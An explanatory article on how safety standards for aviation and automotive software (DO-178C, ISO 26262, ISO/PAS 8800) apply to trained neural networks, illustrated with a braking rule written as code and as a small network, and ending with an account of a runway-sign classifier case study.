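# Verifying machine-learning models against DO-178C and ISO 26262 when humans cannot review them

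## What the standards ask a reviewer to check, and why a trained network resists it

DO-178C and ISO 26262 are the main safety standards for software in civil aircraft and road vehicles. Both depend on qualified people being able to read a program's design and code and judge whether they are right. Machine learning sets a program's behaviour by adjusting numbers until the outputs match a collection of examples, and nobody can judge the resulting large array of numbers by reading it. Developers who want to use machine learning in an aircraft or a car therefore propose to test the model on labelled examples and offer the scores as evidence where the standards call for reading. Whether the scores can replace the reading depends on what reviewers are meant to check, which DO-178C specifies more explicitly than ISO 26262.

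RTCA, a US standards organisation, published the first DO-178 in 1982 and the current revision, C, in December 2011. DO-178C relies heavily on reading because there is no agreed way to put a failure rate on software. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from a vendor of verification tools, explains that engineers know how often a valve or a relay fails and can calculate the risk to the whole system, but software fails through design errors, whose rate they cannot calculate. Aviation therefore adopted design assurance, a set of planned activities throughout development to find and remove design errors. Design assurance let developers do without a failure rate, but machine learning brings it back, because a model's score on test data is an estimate of one.

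### From a system requirement to running code

Before DO-178C applies, a separate safety assessment of the aircraft's systems determines how severe the effects of a software failure could be. It assigns the software an assurance level, from Level A (a failure could be catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety, and no objectives to meet). In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, and they stress how much depends on this separate assessment. DO-178C gives assurance that the software correctly implements its requirements, so developers who follow it will correctly implement even bad requirements.

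Development then starts from system requirements, which describe what the aircraft system must do. Engineers write high-level requirements for the part that falls to software. *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* describes these as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundaries with the system. Designers divide the software into components, which form the architecture, and write low-level requirements for each component, detailed enough for a programmer to write source code directly from them. A compiler turns the source code into executable object code, which runs on the aircraft's computer. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* advises designers to generally avoid writing requirements as code, because a requirement is a property against which people verify the code. This advice is relevant to machine learning.

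Verification applies to every link in the chain. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) describes it as a combination of review, analysis and test. In a review, a qualified person reads a requirement or a piece of code and judges it against stated criteria. An analysis yields a result that someone else can repeat, such as the longest time a routine can take to run. A test executes the software and compares its output with an expected one. The section headings in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) place reviews and analyses of requirements, architecture and source code in section 6.3 of the standard, and testing in section 6.4. The objectives about accuracy, consistency and traceability are all in section 6.3, so a developer who offers test results for them is using a section 6.4 method to meet section 6.3 objectives.

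DO-178C contains 71 objectives, 43 of which concern verification. It also describes activities for meeting them, but Holloway and Graydon point out that these are suggestions and that an applicant may substitute others with the authority's approval. This freedom makes the machine-learning proposals possible.

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. The rigour it requires depends on the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which engineers derive from the severity of the possible harm, how often the car is in the situation that could lead to it, and how well the driver could control the outcome. ASIL A is the lowest level and ASIL D the highest, the reverse of aviation's lettering. DO-178C states an objective and leaves the method open, whereas Part 6 lists methods, such as inspecting a design or analysing code without running it, and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL.

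### The meaning of the objectives

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) gives the purpose of every DO-178C objective, drawing mainly on DO-248C, the standard's companion volume of explanations. The paper is about flight software that keeps learning in the air, but its account of the purposes applies to any software. Table A-4 of DO-178C lists the objectives for verifying the design, and Table A-5 lists those for verifying the code.

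| | Low-level requirements (Table A-4) | Source code (Table A-5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | They satisfy the high-level requirements. Any derived requirement, meaning one with no parent above it, has a justification and a correct definition. | It implements the low-level requirements accurately and completely, contains no undocumented function, and matches the data flow and control flow of the architecture. |
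| **Accurate and consistent** | Each is accurate, unambiguous and sufficiently detailed, and they are consistent. | It is correct and consistent in its use of memory stack, arithmetic overflow and resolution, competition for resources, worst-case timing, exception handling, uninitialised or unused variables and constants, and data corruption when tasks or interrupts conflict. |
| **Traceable** | Links downward show that low-level requirements fulfil every high-level one. Links upward expose any function that no high-level requirement calls for. | Links downward show that code fulfils every low-level requirement. Links upward expose any code that no low-level requirement supports, so that developers can remove it. |

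"Accurate and consistent" means different things in the two columns. For a low-level requirement, the reviewer checks whether it states the right thing clearly enough to build from. For code, the phrase concerns how well the code is written, and software tools can check much of the list. Another objective in Table A-4 covers the accuracy of algorithms, where reviewers look most closely at discontinuities, the places where a formula jumps or changes form.

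Traceability runs both ways because aviation rules allow airborne software to implement only the aircraft's intended functions. Rapita Systems explain that the downward links show that no intended function is missing, and the upward links show that everything in the implementation serves one.

DO-178C does not define "accurate", so Holloway and Graydon had to assume in their reconstruction that the parties have agreed on a definition elsewhere. Neither the standard nor its companion volume explains why most of the objectives are enough to support the conclusions drawn from them. The committee members who drafted the standard largely agreed that the objectives were necessary, but not on why. Holloway and Graydon suggest that these missing reasons may help explain why applicants report differences between assessors. The lack of stated reasons is a particular problem for an applicant who wants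 to replace review with test data, because the applicant has to argue that the data serves the same purpose as the review, and that purpose is often a matter of opinion.

### How the list grows from Level D to Level A

The higher levels keep everything from the lower ones and add to it.

| Level | Verification objectives that it adds |
|---|---|
| **D** | High-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent. The executable code complies with the high-level requirements, copes with abnormal inputs and is compatible with its computer. Tests cover every high-level requirement. Barriers between software components hold, and any separate file of parameters is correct and complete. |
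| **C** | High-level requirements are verifiable, follow the project's standards and use accurate algorithms. Low-level requirements, architecture and source code all come under review, including the objectives on compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability. Tests exercise the low-level requirements, every statement of the code, and the data and control links between components. |
| **B** | Requirements and architecture are compatible with the target computer, and design and code are verifiable. Tests exercise both outcomes of every decision in the code. Many objectives now require independence. |
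| **A** | Tests show that each condition inside a decision can change its outcome by itself (modified condition/decision coverage). Verification extends to any object code that the compiler added. More objectives require independence. |

Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* defines independence as having an item verified by people who did not develop it. Level B requires this for the accuracy and consistency of low-level requirements, so someone other than the developer must be able to understand the design.

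The step from Level D to Level C matters most for machine learning, because from Level C upward somebody has to verify the low-level requirements. Only nine of the 43 verification objectives apply at Level D, and none of them concerns low-level requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) relied on this in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* to argue that a trained network can meet every applicable objective at Level D if its developers treat the trained model as the low-level requirements.

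### Networks, weights and data

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, identical steps. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and in the commonest design replaces a negative total with zero before passing it on. The last layer produces the answer, perhaps the probability that the image contains a pedestrian. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers and units and the connections between them. They do not choose the weights. (The constants are also products of training, and for simplicity "weights" here includes them.)

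Training sets the weights. A training program typically starts with random weights, runs the network on an example whose right answer is known, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a large collection of examples, the training data, until the errors stop shrinking. A network can do well on those examples and badly on new ones, so developers keep back a separate collection, the test data, and measure the finished network on that. They usually freeze the weights for use in a vehicle. The code that then runs the network, called inference code, only multiplies, adds and compares.

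### A braking rule written twice

Suppose a car must brake when it is too close to the vehicle ahead for the speed at which it is closing the gap. A designer writes five low-level requirements, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second:

- LLR-1: The safe gap is 5 metres plus the distance covered in 2 seconds at the closing speed.
- LLR-2: The shortfall is the safe gap minus the measured gap.
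- LLR-3: If there is no shortfall, the brake demand is 0.
- LLR-4: If the shortfall is 10 metres or more, the brake demand is 1, which is full braking.
- LLR-5: Otherwise the brake demand is the shortfall divided by 10.

A programmer turns them into ten lines:

```
 1  float brake_demand(float gap, float speed)
 2  {
 3      float safe_gap  = 5.0 + 2.0 * speed;   /* LLR-1 */
 4      float shortfall = safe_gap - gap;      /* LLR-2 */
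 5      if (shortfall <= 0.0)                  /* LLR-3 */
 6          return 0.0;
 7      if (shortfall >= 10.0)                 /* LLR-4 */
 8          return 1.0;
 9      return shortfall / 10.0;               /* LLR-5 */
10  }
```

A reviewer can check the objectives one at a time. The requirements are consistent, because LLR-3, LLR-4 and LLR-5 cover every shortfall without overlapping. The algorithm's demand never jumps, because the sloping part gives 0 at a shortfall of 0 and 1 at a shortfall of 10. Each requirement traces to a line of code, and every line traces back to a requirement. The 2-second figure is stated in one sentence, so a reviewer who doubts that it is long enough can ask its author to defend it.

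The following network has two inputs, four units and sixteen weights:

```
h1 = max(0,  0.64*speed + 0.36*gap + 1.48)
h2 = max(0,  0.30*speed + 0.70*gap + 0.60)
h3 = max(0, -0.80*speed + 0.40*gap - 2.00)
h4 = max(0,  0.32*speed - 0.16*gap - 0.80)

brake_demand = 0.50*h1 - 0.40*h2 + 0.25*h3 - 0.625*h4
```

For every gap and closing speed from zero upward, it gives the same answer as the ten lines, apart from rounding. At a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second, for instance, both give a demand of 0.5. (These weights come from algebra, to make the match exact. Training would reach an approximate match with untidier numbers.)

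No requirement contains or implies the 0.70 weight in the second unit, so a reviewer has nothing to compare it with. Yet if it were 0.69, the car would apply 40 per cent braking at a gap of 100 metres and a closing speed of 15, where the rule calls for none.

A patient reader could still work out the rule by hand from sixteen numbers. A two-unit network can implement the same rule with weights that are all easy to explain. Its units compute 2 × speed − gap + 5 and 2 × speed − gap − 5, negative values become zero, and the output is a tenth of the difference between the results. But training measures only the outputs, on which the two networks score equally. In practice, developers use machine learning for tasks where no one can write the rule down, such as recognising a pedestrian, rather than to replace ten lines of code. A network for such a task may have millions of weights, and the reader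 has no equivalent of LLR-1 to LLR-5 to look for in them. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, attributes the need for new assurance methods partly to this lack of explicitly specified behaviour.

### Three separate breakdowns

**A reviewer cannot read the design.** The network meets parts of the accuracy objective because it is unambiguous and very detailed. But it contains no statements that a person could compare with the designer's intention and judge right or wrong. Reviewing it for consistency is also uninformative. Requirements such as LLR-3 and LLR-4 could contradict each other, but weights such as 0.64 and 0.30 cannot, so a reviewer learns nothing from finding no contradictions among the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that traditional human review cannot verify the accuracy, consistency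 or traceability of such a model. They suggest that running the model on test data could help with some of the objectives.

**Weights do not trace to requirements.** This would be true even if somebody understood the network completely. If the safety team lengthens the 2 seconds in LLR-1 to 2.5, one number changes on line 3 of the code. In the network, three weights in three different units must change, from 0.64 to 0.74, from −0.80 to −1.00 and from 0.32 to 0.40. Each of these weights also helps implement LLR-2 and at least one other requirement. Because the links between requirements and weights are many-to-many, tracing weights back to requirements cannot expose functions that nobody asked for, which is the main purpose of tracing upward.

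Neither of DO-178C's two apparent workarounds solves this problem. Developers could call each weight a derived requirement, which needs no parent requirement. But they would have to justify each one and report it to the safety assessment, and a safety engineer cannot assess a weight whose only justification is that training produced it. Developers could instead call the weights a parameter data item, the standard's category for files such as configuration tables and databases that alter what software does without altering its code. Dmitriev and colleagues rejected this option because the standard then requires verification of all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which they consider impossible for a large network.

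**Structural coverage doesn't show whether the tests of a trained network were adequate.** For ordinary code, developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. The ten braking lines need at least three tests, one for each return statement. If a programmer had added a special case for gaps over 120 metres, tests written from the requirements could easily miss it, but the coverage report would show that no test ran that line.

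The network's inference code is a short loop that handles each unit in turn and contains a single decision, whether the total is negative. The test at 30 metres and 15 metres per second executes every statement. It also exercises both outcomes of the decision, because two of the four totals are positive and two are negative, so this one test achieves full coverage, even by the measure for Level A. If the last weight is changed from −0.625 to zero, the same test still passes, with an output of 0.5, and coverage is still complete. But at a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the output is now 3.5, which is three and a half times full braking. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a published study of deep networks in which one randomly picked input likewise covered all the code.

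An applicant cannot claim to have reviewed or traced a network's weights, and the authority can easily see that gap. But the same applicant can truthfully report 100 per cent structural coverage and meet that objective as written. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that the objective is achievable but call the measure unrepresentative, because the network's behaviour lies in the data rather than in the code that processes it. They recommend further activities to look for unintended functions.

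### What people can still review

Reviewers can still do much of the work that doesn't involve interpreting the weights. High-level requirements are ordinary text, so reviewers can check them for accuracy, consistency and traceability to the system requirements as they always have. Requirements for a perception task leave more undefined than those for a braking rule. For example, a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres doesn't specify whether it covers a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, but a reviewer can see that gap and ask for a definition.

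The network's architecture can be described in a short document that gives the size of the input, the type and number of layers, and the form of the output. A reviewer can ask the designers to justify each choice. Inference code is in some respects easier to verify than conventional code. It is brief and repetitive, and an ordinary network performs the same operations for every input, which makes worst-case timing easier to analyse. Nearly everything in the Table A-5 entry for accurate and consistent code, from overflow to uninitialised variables, applies to inference code without change. The objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance also carry over. Dmitriev and colleagues find them achievable at any assurance level, but warn that configuration management may need special attention where data sets are very large.

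A reviewer can inspect the data sets one item at a time to check whether images are labeled correctly, whether the collection includes rain and dusk, and whether test images have leaked into the training data. The reviewer can also inspect the test procedures and expected results. This review can establish that the test was fair, but it gives no insight into the weights. The only evidence of how the network will handle inputs outside the test set is its score on the inputs within it.

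## ISO 26262 assessed technique by technique for machine learning

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists methods, so an assessor can check whether each one still works on a trained model. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) did this for the standard's 2011 first edition in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to the software unit, the smallest piece that developers design and test separately, and 41 apply to the architecture that connects the units.

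The three researchers, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, assumed that a trained model would only be used as a unit inside an otherwise conventional design. They ruled out end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network may develop something like units inside it, but a slightly different training set can rearrange them, so an assessor has no stable parts to examine.

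### Which techniques carry over

Some techniques apply to a trained model unchanged. One is boundary value analysis, which tests at the edges of a range. In the braking example, a tester can try shortfalls of exactly 0 and exactly 10 metres without knowing whether ten lines of code or sixteen weights produced the answer. Other techniques apply only if developers adapt them. Salay and colleagues put the walk-through, in which people read through the software together, in this group. The remaining techniques, such as a ban on using one variable name for two purposes, do not apply to an array of weights because they are rules about the text of a program.

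About 40 per cent of the unit-level techniques fall into the group that does not apply, and the share is much the same whether one counts every technique or only the recommended ones. That is roughly 14 of the 34. Most of them are probably the ten design principles for source code, which include avoiding recursion and limiting the use of pointers. (The inference code that runs the network can still follow these principles.)

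A significant share of the techniques in ISO 26262 applies unchanged to machine learning, and this share is larger among those the standard highly recommends. But the results vary widely between ASILs, and most of the highly recommended techniques that apply unchanged do so at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

Most of the techniques that still apply to machine learning are black-box techniques, which use only inputs and outputs. Fault injection is an exception. Engineers deliberately damage the software to see how it behaves, and in a neural network they can do this by cutting connections or changing weights at random.

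Black-box techniques still require someone to know the correct output. The boundaries at 0 and 10 metres came from written requirements, but no requirement defines the boundary between a pedestrian and everything else. The 2017 classification rates these techniques as more applicable to machine learning than this problem justifies, and a 2018 follow-up by two of the same researchers qualifies that rating.

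### Scoring the two obstacles

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) assesses every requirement of Part 6 and proposes changes. It counts 83 methods instead of 75, and the extra eight appear to be the coding guidelines. It attributes the difficulty of applying Part 6 to machine learning to the fact that nobody can completely specify a task such as recognising a pedestrian or interpret the trained network.

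To measure the damage from each obstacle, they gave every method a weight R at each ASIL: 2 if the standard highly recommends it, 1 if it recommends it, and 0 otherwise. They set C to 1 for a method that still works despite the obstacle and to 0 for one that doesn't. The score for an ASIL is the weighted share of methods that remain:

```
score = sum of (C × R) / sum of R
```

For example, if ISO 26262 highly recommends one method and recommends another at a given ASIL, and only the second still works, the score is 1/3. Salay and Czarnecki scored verification and testing separately and averaged each over the four ASILs.

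| | Verification methods remaining | Testing methods remaining |
|---|---|---|
| **No specification, but people can interpret the implementation** | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| **A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation** | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The 0.97 score for testing assumes a complete specification. A pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, and the table leaves out that combination. Any method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is missing, so the scores for that combination can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These scores are rough measures because they count methods regardless of how many faults each one finds.

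### What replaces the specification

Salay and Czarnecki propose twelve new requirements and amend three existing ones. Under the earliest in the process, developers must not use machine learning for a safety requirement if they can specify it completely and write an acceptable program for it. This rules out machine learning for detecting obstacles within 10 metres, which conventional processing of lidar or radar signals can do, but not for detecting pedestrians within 10 metres. Developers can sometimes substitute the easier obstacle requirement for the pedestrian one, since a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. The substitution fails if the car must hit one of two obstacles and has to know which is the pedestrian.

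Where machine learning is unavoidable, developers would write a partial specification, a set of statements that must hold for every input. For example, it could state that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, or that a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected, counts as a pedestrian. It could also include invariants, which state that a certain change to the input, such as shifting the picture one pixel to the right, should not change the output. If F is the classifier and g is the shift, the invariant is F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. Each of these statements covers far more inputs than any test set could.

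Rules about a pedestrian's height or shape also leave most of the task undefined. A postbox is less than 8 feet tall, and a person in a wheelchair does not match a standing figure. "Leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian", which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body with a model of connected parts, which people can interpret and a computer can compare with an image. But this model still has to learn some of its content from examples.

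Developers would also write requirements for the data, which would have to cover the range of possible inputs and include more examples where an error would be more dangerous. Reviewers would check the collected data against these requirements instead of reviewing the weights. This improves on an arbitrary collection of images, but reviewers can only check for conditions that somebody thought to list. Developers can cover some missing cases by altering existing images, for example by adding snow to a street scene whose correct label they already know. For cases that nobody has foreseen, Salay and Czarnecki suggest searching for rare events in simulation, or running two different autopilots in the same car and recording when they disagree. They also suggest having the car detect unfamiliar inputs on the road and fall back to an emergency action.

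Their reading of the testing requirements is stricter than normal machine-learning practice. Part 6 requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, so they conclude that developers at every ASIL must treat each failure on the test set as serious and assess it. A low failure rate is acceptable in hardware because nobody can eliminate random breakdowns, but developers can eliminate software errors on known inputs. A detector that is right on 99 per cent of 10,000 test images would leave 100 failures to investigate.

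The scheme would also require developers to establish why each test passed or failed, because a network that gives the right answer for the wrong reason contains a kind of unintended function. Developers would therefore need some ability to interpret the network, and a test score alone would not satisfy even the scheme's testing requirements.

### The eight verification methods

Part 6 has a separate table of methods for verifying unit design and implementation. The last column below gives the replacements or adaptations Salay and Czarnecki suggest.

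| Method | What it catches in ordinary software | Does it work on a network? | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Walk-through** | Faulty logic, as the author leads colleagues through the work | Only if people can interpret the model | A more interpretable model, or explanations of the trained one |
| **Inspection** | Departures from the design and from set criteria, found by reviewers | Only if people can interpret the model | The same as for a walk-through |
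| **Semi-formal verification** | Mismatches between design and implementation, through a mixture of formal analysis and testing | Partly | Falsification, an automated search for inputs that give wrong outputs, or provers that combine several techniques |
| **Formal verification** | Any violation of a specification, through mathematical proof | For properties that somebody can state formally | Proof that the model satisfies its partial specification |
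| **Control-flow analysis** | Unreachable code, endless loops and steps in the wrong order | It runs, but has almost nothing to find | The control-flow structure of a model that has one, such as a decision tree |
| **Data-flow analysis** | Variables that the program reads before setting, or sets and never uses | It runs, but reveals little about behaviour | The data-flow structure of the network |
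| **Static code analysis** | Coding errors that a tool can find without running the program | Not in its usual form | Tools that check properties of the network, or explanations of its outputs |
| **Semantic code analysis** | Errors in what the code computes, such as values outside their permitted range | In principle, without anyone interpreting the network | Translation into an equivalent form that existing tools can analyse |

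The first two rows cover the human review that machine learning removes, and Salay and Czarnecki have no replacement that works on a large network today. They would require developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and to justify anything less interpretable. For perception, the more powerful models are typically harder to interpret, so developers would often meet this requirement by justifying a model that reviewers still cannot follow. Salay and Czarnecki make a good case for continuing to work on interpretation. Everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like, so a reviewer who could follow a detector's logic would recognise a bad rule even without a specification.

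Explanations of individual decisions are a weaker substitute for a code walk-through. A heat map can show which parts of one image most influenced the network, but a walk-through of the braking code covers every gap and speed. The explanation must also describe the calculation the network actually performed. Salay and Czarnecki reject explanations from a system trained to imitate how a person would justify the same answer.

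Property checking is much stronger where someone can state a useful property. For the braking network, one such property is that the demand always lies between 0 and 1. A tool that checked this for every permitted gap and speed would find the deleted weight that structural coverage missed. Engineers have proved properties of this kind for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, whose inputs are also a few measured quantities. For a network that reads camera images, they can check whether small changes in brightness alter the answer, but a network that is wrong on every image can still pass that check.

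Data-flow analysis can be carried out on a neural network without serving its purpose. In the braking network, both inputs reach all four units and all four units reach the output. That remains true if the 0.70 weight becomes 0.69, the change that makes the car brake for no reason at a gap of 100 metres. An engineer could therefore find nothing wrong with the data-flow diagram and report the analysis as complete.

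Falsification can find real failures, but it needs a test oracle, a source of correct answers. A simulator can provide one because it sets each pedestrian's position. If the search finds no failures, the model has only passed more tests. For semantic analysis, Salay and Czarnecki cite an example that extracts a state machine from a recurrent network, which processes sequences, so the example doesn't carry over directly to the networks usually used for camera images.

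### Stating the intent of a technique

Salay and colleagues proposed in 2017 that ISO 26262 should describe the intent and maturity of techniques instead of their details. Their example is the rule about variable names, which is meant to prevent confusion that could hide a bug. The standard could instead specify "accepted clarity increasing techniques" and let developers choose them. This would also remove a bias towards languages such as C and against other established styles of programming.

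Replacing the variable-name rule with a broader requirement to make the design clear would make it harder to pass with weak evidence. A file of weights has no variable names, recursion or unconditional jumps, so a developer could truthfully report that it breaks none of the rules about them. Under the broader requirement, the developer would have to show that somebody could understand the network.

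Structural coverage gives more reason for concern. Part 6 states that its intent is to evaluate whether the test cases are complete and to demonstrate that there is no unintended functionality. Salay and Czarnecki say that alternative metrics, such as neuron coverage, can achieve this for machine learning. In its simplest form, neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose output is above zero in at least one test.

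In the braking network, tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a fault. Suppose the second unit has the faulty weight of 0.69. One test uses a gap of 6 metres and a closing speed of zero, and another uses a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second. Together they switch on all four units, so neuron coverage is complete. The network outputs about 0.02 and 1.04, where the rule gives 0 and 1, so both tests pass if the tester allows an error of 0.05. Neither test reveals the needless braking at a gap of 100 metres.

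Neuron coverage improves on statement coverage because it requires at least one test in the full-braking range, where deleting the weight causes errors. But it does not show that the network has no unintended functions. An assessor who asked only for a coverage metric suited to neural networks would accept it, but planting faults in a network and checking whether the tests expose them would reveal its limits.

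Salay and colleagues included maturity in their proposal, which should keep out untried techniques. But a year later, Salay and Czarnecki wrote that machine-learning engineering is immature and that most of its best practices have yet to achieve consensus. If no techniques are generally accepted, then either nothing qualifies or each assessor decides. If each assessor decides, their judgments may differ, since Holloway and Graydon, in their work on DO-178C, connect unstated reasons with differences between assessors.

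Even careful authors can lower their standard of evidence. Salay and Czarnecki require explanations to reflect the model's actual reasoning, but when they list replacements for static code analysis, they ask only for explanations that people can understand. Intent-based wording is therefore safe only if the applicant must also show that the replacement finds the kinds of fault the original technique was meant to find. By that test, property checking can replace some code analysis, but a data-flow diagram of a network cannot replace any technique.

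### Industry questions in 2017 and 2018

Swedish companies were working on the same problems at about this time. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with automotive specialists in a project whose partners included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The discussions used the example of a camera that detects animals on the road. A missed animal could lead to a collision, and a false alarm could make the car brake suddenly and be hit from behind.

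Workshop participants raised open questions about whether ISO 26262 would count a deep network as a software unit or as a larger component, what complete test coverage would mean for one, and which accuracy metrics belonged in its requirements. They also asked whether they could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure and use the standard's numerical targets for hardware. That would have let them use a test score directly as safety evidence, but it conflicts with Salay and Czarnecki's view that developers must assess every known software error. Writing verifiable low-level requirements appeared to be one of the greatest challenges.

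Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in July and August 2017, 20 of whom worked in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations regarded verification and validation of machine learning as particularly difficult, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared for it. Simulated test cases were the most popular solution, and 18 respondents called them extremely promising. The researchers recruited through their own network and LinkedIn groups, and none of the respondents claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the survey shows what safety engineers thought at the time but is weak evidence about which methods work.

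The researchers doubted that any quick fix to ISO 26262 would be enough and expected that the industry would probably need new standards.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the division of labour

The second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles but did not settle the questions about machine learning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addressed those in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, has different approval criteria from a full International Standard.

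ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two standards that deal with different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that changes one of a network's weights. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), including harm from a system that works as built but does not perform well enough. A network that misses pedestrians at dusk because it was trained on too few dark images falls under ISO 21448.

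Salay and Czarnecki noted in 2018 that the SOTIF standard (ISO 21448), then still a draft, addressed performance limits through hazard analysis and vehicle-level testing but set no software development requirements like those in Part 6 of ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 partly fills this gap by adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extending ISO 21448 for their performance limits. It also applies to some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. The older standards still cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle.

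Its treatment of data is close to what Salay and Czarnecki had asked for. It sets out a life cycle that begins with a safety analysis of the data set and continues through requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. These stages are much like those of software development, and people can review the data set at each one.

ISO/PAS 8800 has guidance on testing the AI component, integrating it into the larger system, choosing between virtual and physical tests, and evaluating safety-related performance. Its annexes on identifying software units in systems that use neural networks and on typical performance metrics address several of the questions from the Swedish workshops. Annex C, a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, is the closest counterpart to the Waterloo analyses. In the August 2024 draft, this annex includes a section on tailoring the 2018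 edition of Part 6. The annex is informative, so its guidance is not binding.

The binding part relies more on argument than on lists of methods. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for the document to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. For each project, manufacturers instead build an assurance argument, a structured case that links safety claims to evidence. The document covers the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the finished argument.

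In 2017, Salay and colleagues proposed that ISO 26262 state a purpose for each technique. ISO/PAS 8800 goes further by leaving the manufacturer to explain how all the evidence together shows that the system is safe. To argue this well, the manufacturer would have to explain why a test score supports a particular claim, which a checklist of methods doesn't require. The ISO draft gave examples of how to justify the individual assumptions, inferences and pieces of evidence in an argument. But the manufacturer chooses the claims as well as the evidence, so a weak argument can be accepted unless the evaluator knows enough to challenge it. SMIRK, an openly published pedestrian braking system, shows how much work a complete argument of this kind takes.

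### The standards in late 2026

ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, according to its records, and plans to replace it with a series of full International Standards. It registered the first two parts in October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements that apply to any type of AI. More detailed requirements for machine learning will come in later parts. Two supporting reports have been in preparation since June. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

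The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. Its Part 8 contains the general verification rules that Part 6 refers to. National standards bodies began a 12-week ballot on the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. If that wording stays, Part 8 will still not cover how reliably a network recognises pedestrians when nothing in it has malfunctioned.

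## A runway sign classifier taken through DO-178C

Carmakers now have ISO/PAS 8800, but aviation had nothing comparable when Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich and Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center investigated how far an applicant could get with DO-178C as it stands. They first argued on paper that a trained network could meet every objective at Level D. They then tested the argument by building a system that uses a camera and a neural network to find the signs beside an airport's taxiways. Later they extended the work to Level C, which requires a review of low-level requirements.

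### How a trained network becomes a set of low-level requirements

Dmitriev and colleagues start by moving training out of the software life cycle, so DO-178C, which has no provisions for training, doesn't need any. In their proposed scheme, systems engineers collect the data, train the network and freeze its weights. Software engineers receive the finished network and write the code that runs it.

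The precedent comes from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development. Engineers who work this way draw the design as a diagram that a computer can execute, and often generate the source code from it. *DO-178C Workflow with Qualified Code Generation* (Ramirez Perez, 2018) reproduces a table of DO-331's five examples of how systems and software engineers can divide the work. In the fifth, the systems engineers hand over the written requirements and the finished design model, and the software engineers go straight to source code. Any model that engineers use to generate source code counts as a design model, so a trained network qualifies.

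The network then serves as the low-level requirements. By definition, a programmer must be able to write source code from these without further information. The network meets this definition because it specifies every multiplication, addition and comparison, and all the numbers. The programmer may still need some text, for instance to specify the library that multiplies matrices. The written requirements that guided the training serve as the high-level requirements.

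The weights meet the definition of a low-level requirement, and a programmer can confirm that the code matches them exactly. But a low-level requirement must also be checkable against what the designer wanted, and nobody can check the weights that way.

Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) applied the same definition in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* and reached a different answer. In their scheme, the training data, the network's architecture and the learning configuration (the settings, random seeds and software versions of the training run) stand in for the low-level requirements, because together they are enough to produce the weights. The weights are then part of the source code. They also doubted that a task worth giving to a network has true low-level requirements, since engineers who could break it down that far would program it themselves. Both schemes fit the wording of DO-178C,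 but nobody has reviewed the weights, whether they count as design or as generated code. If they are generated code, nobody has verified the generator either.

The last step uses the test data. DO-331 lets developers run a design model on a desktop computer, which it calls simulation, and offer the results as evidence about the design. Running a network on labelled images looks similar, because engineers compare its outputs with expected ones. A note to the supplement's table of design objectives allows simulation for seven of the thirteen. These include the accuracy and consistency of low-level requirements, their compliance with high-level requirements, and the accuracy of algorithms, but not traceability.

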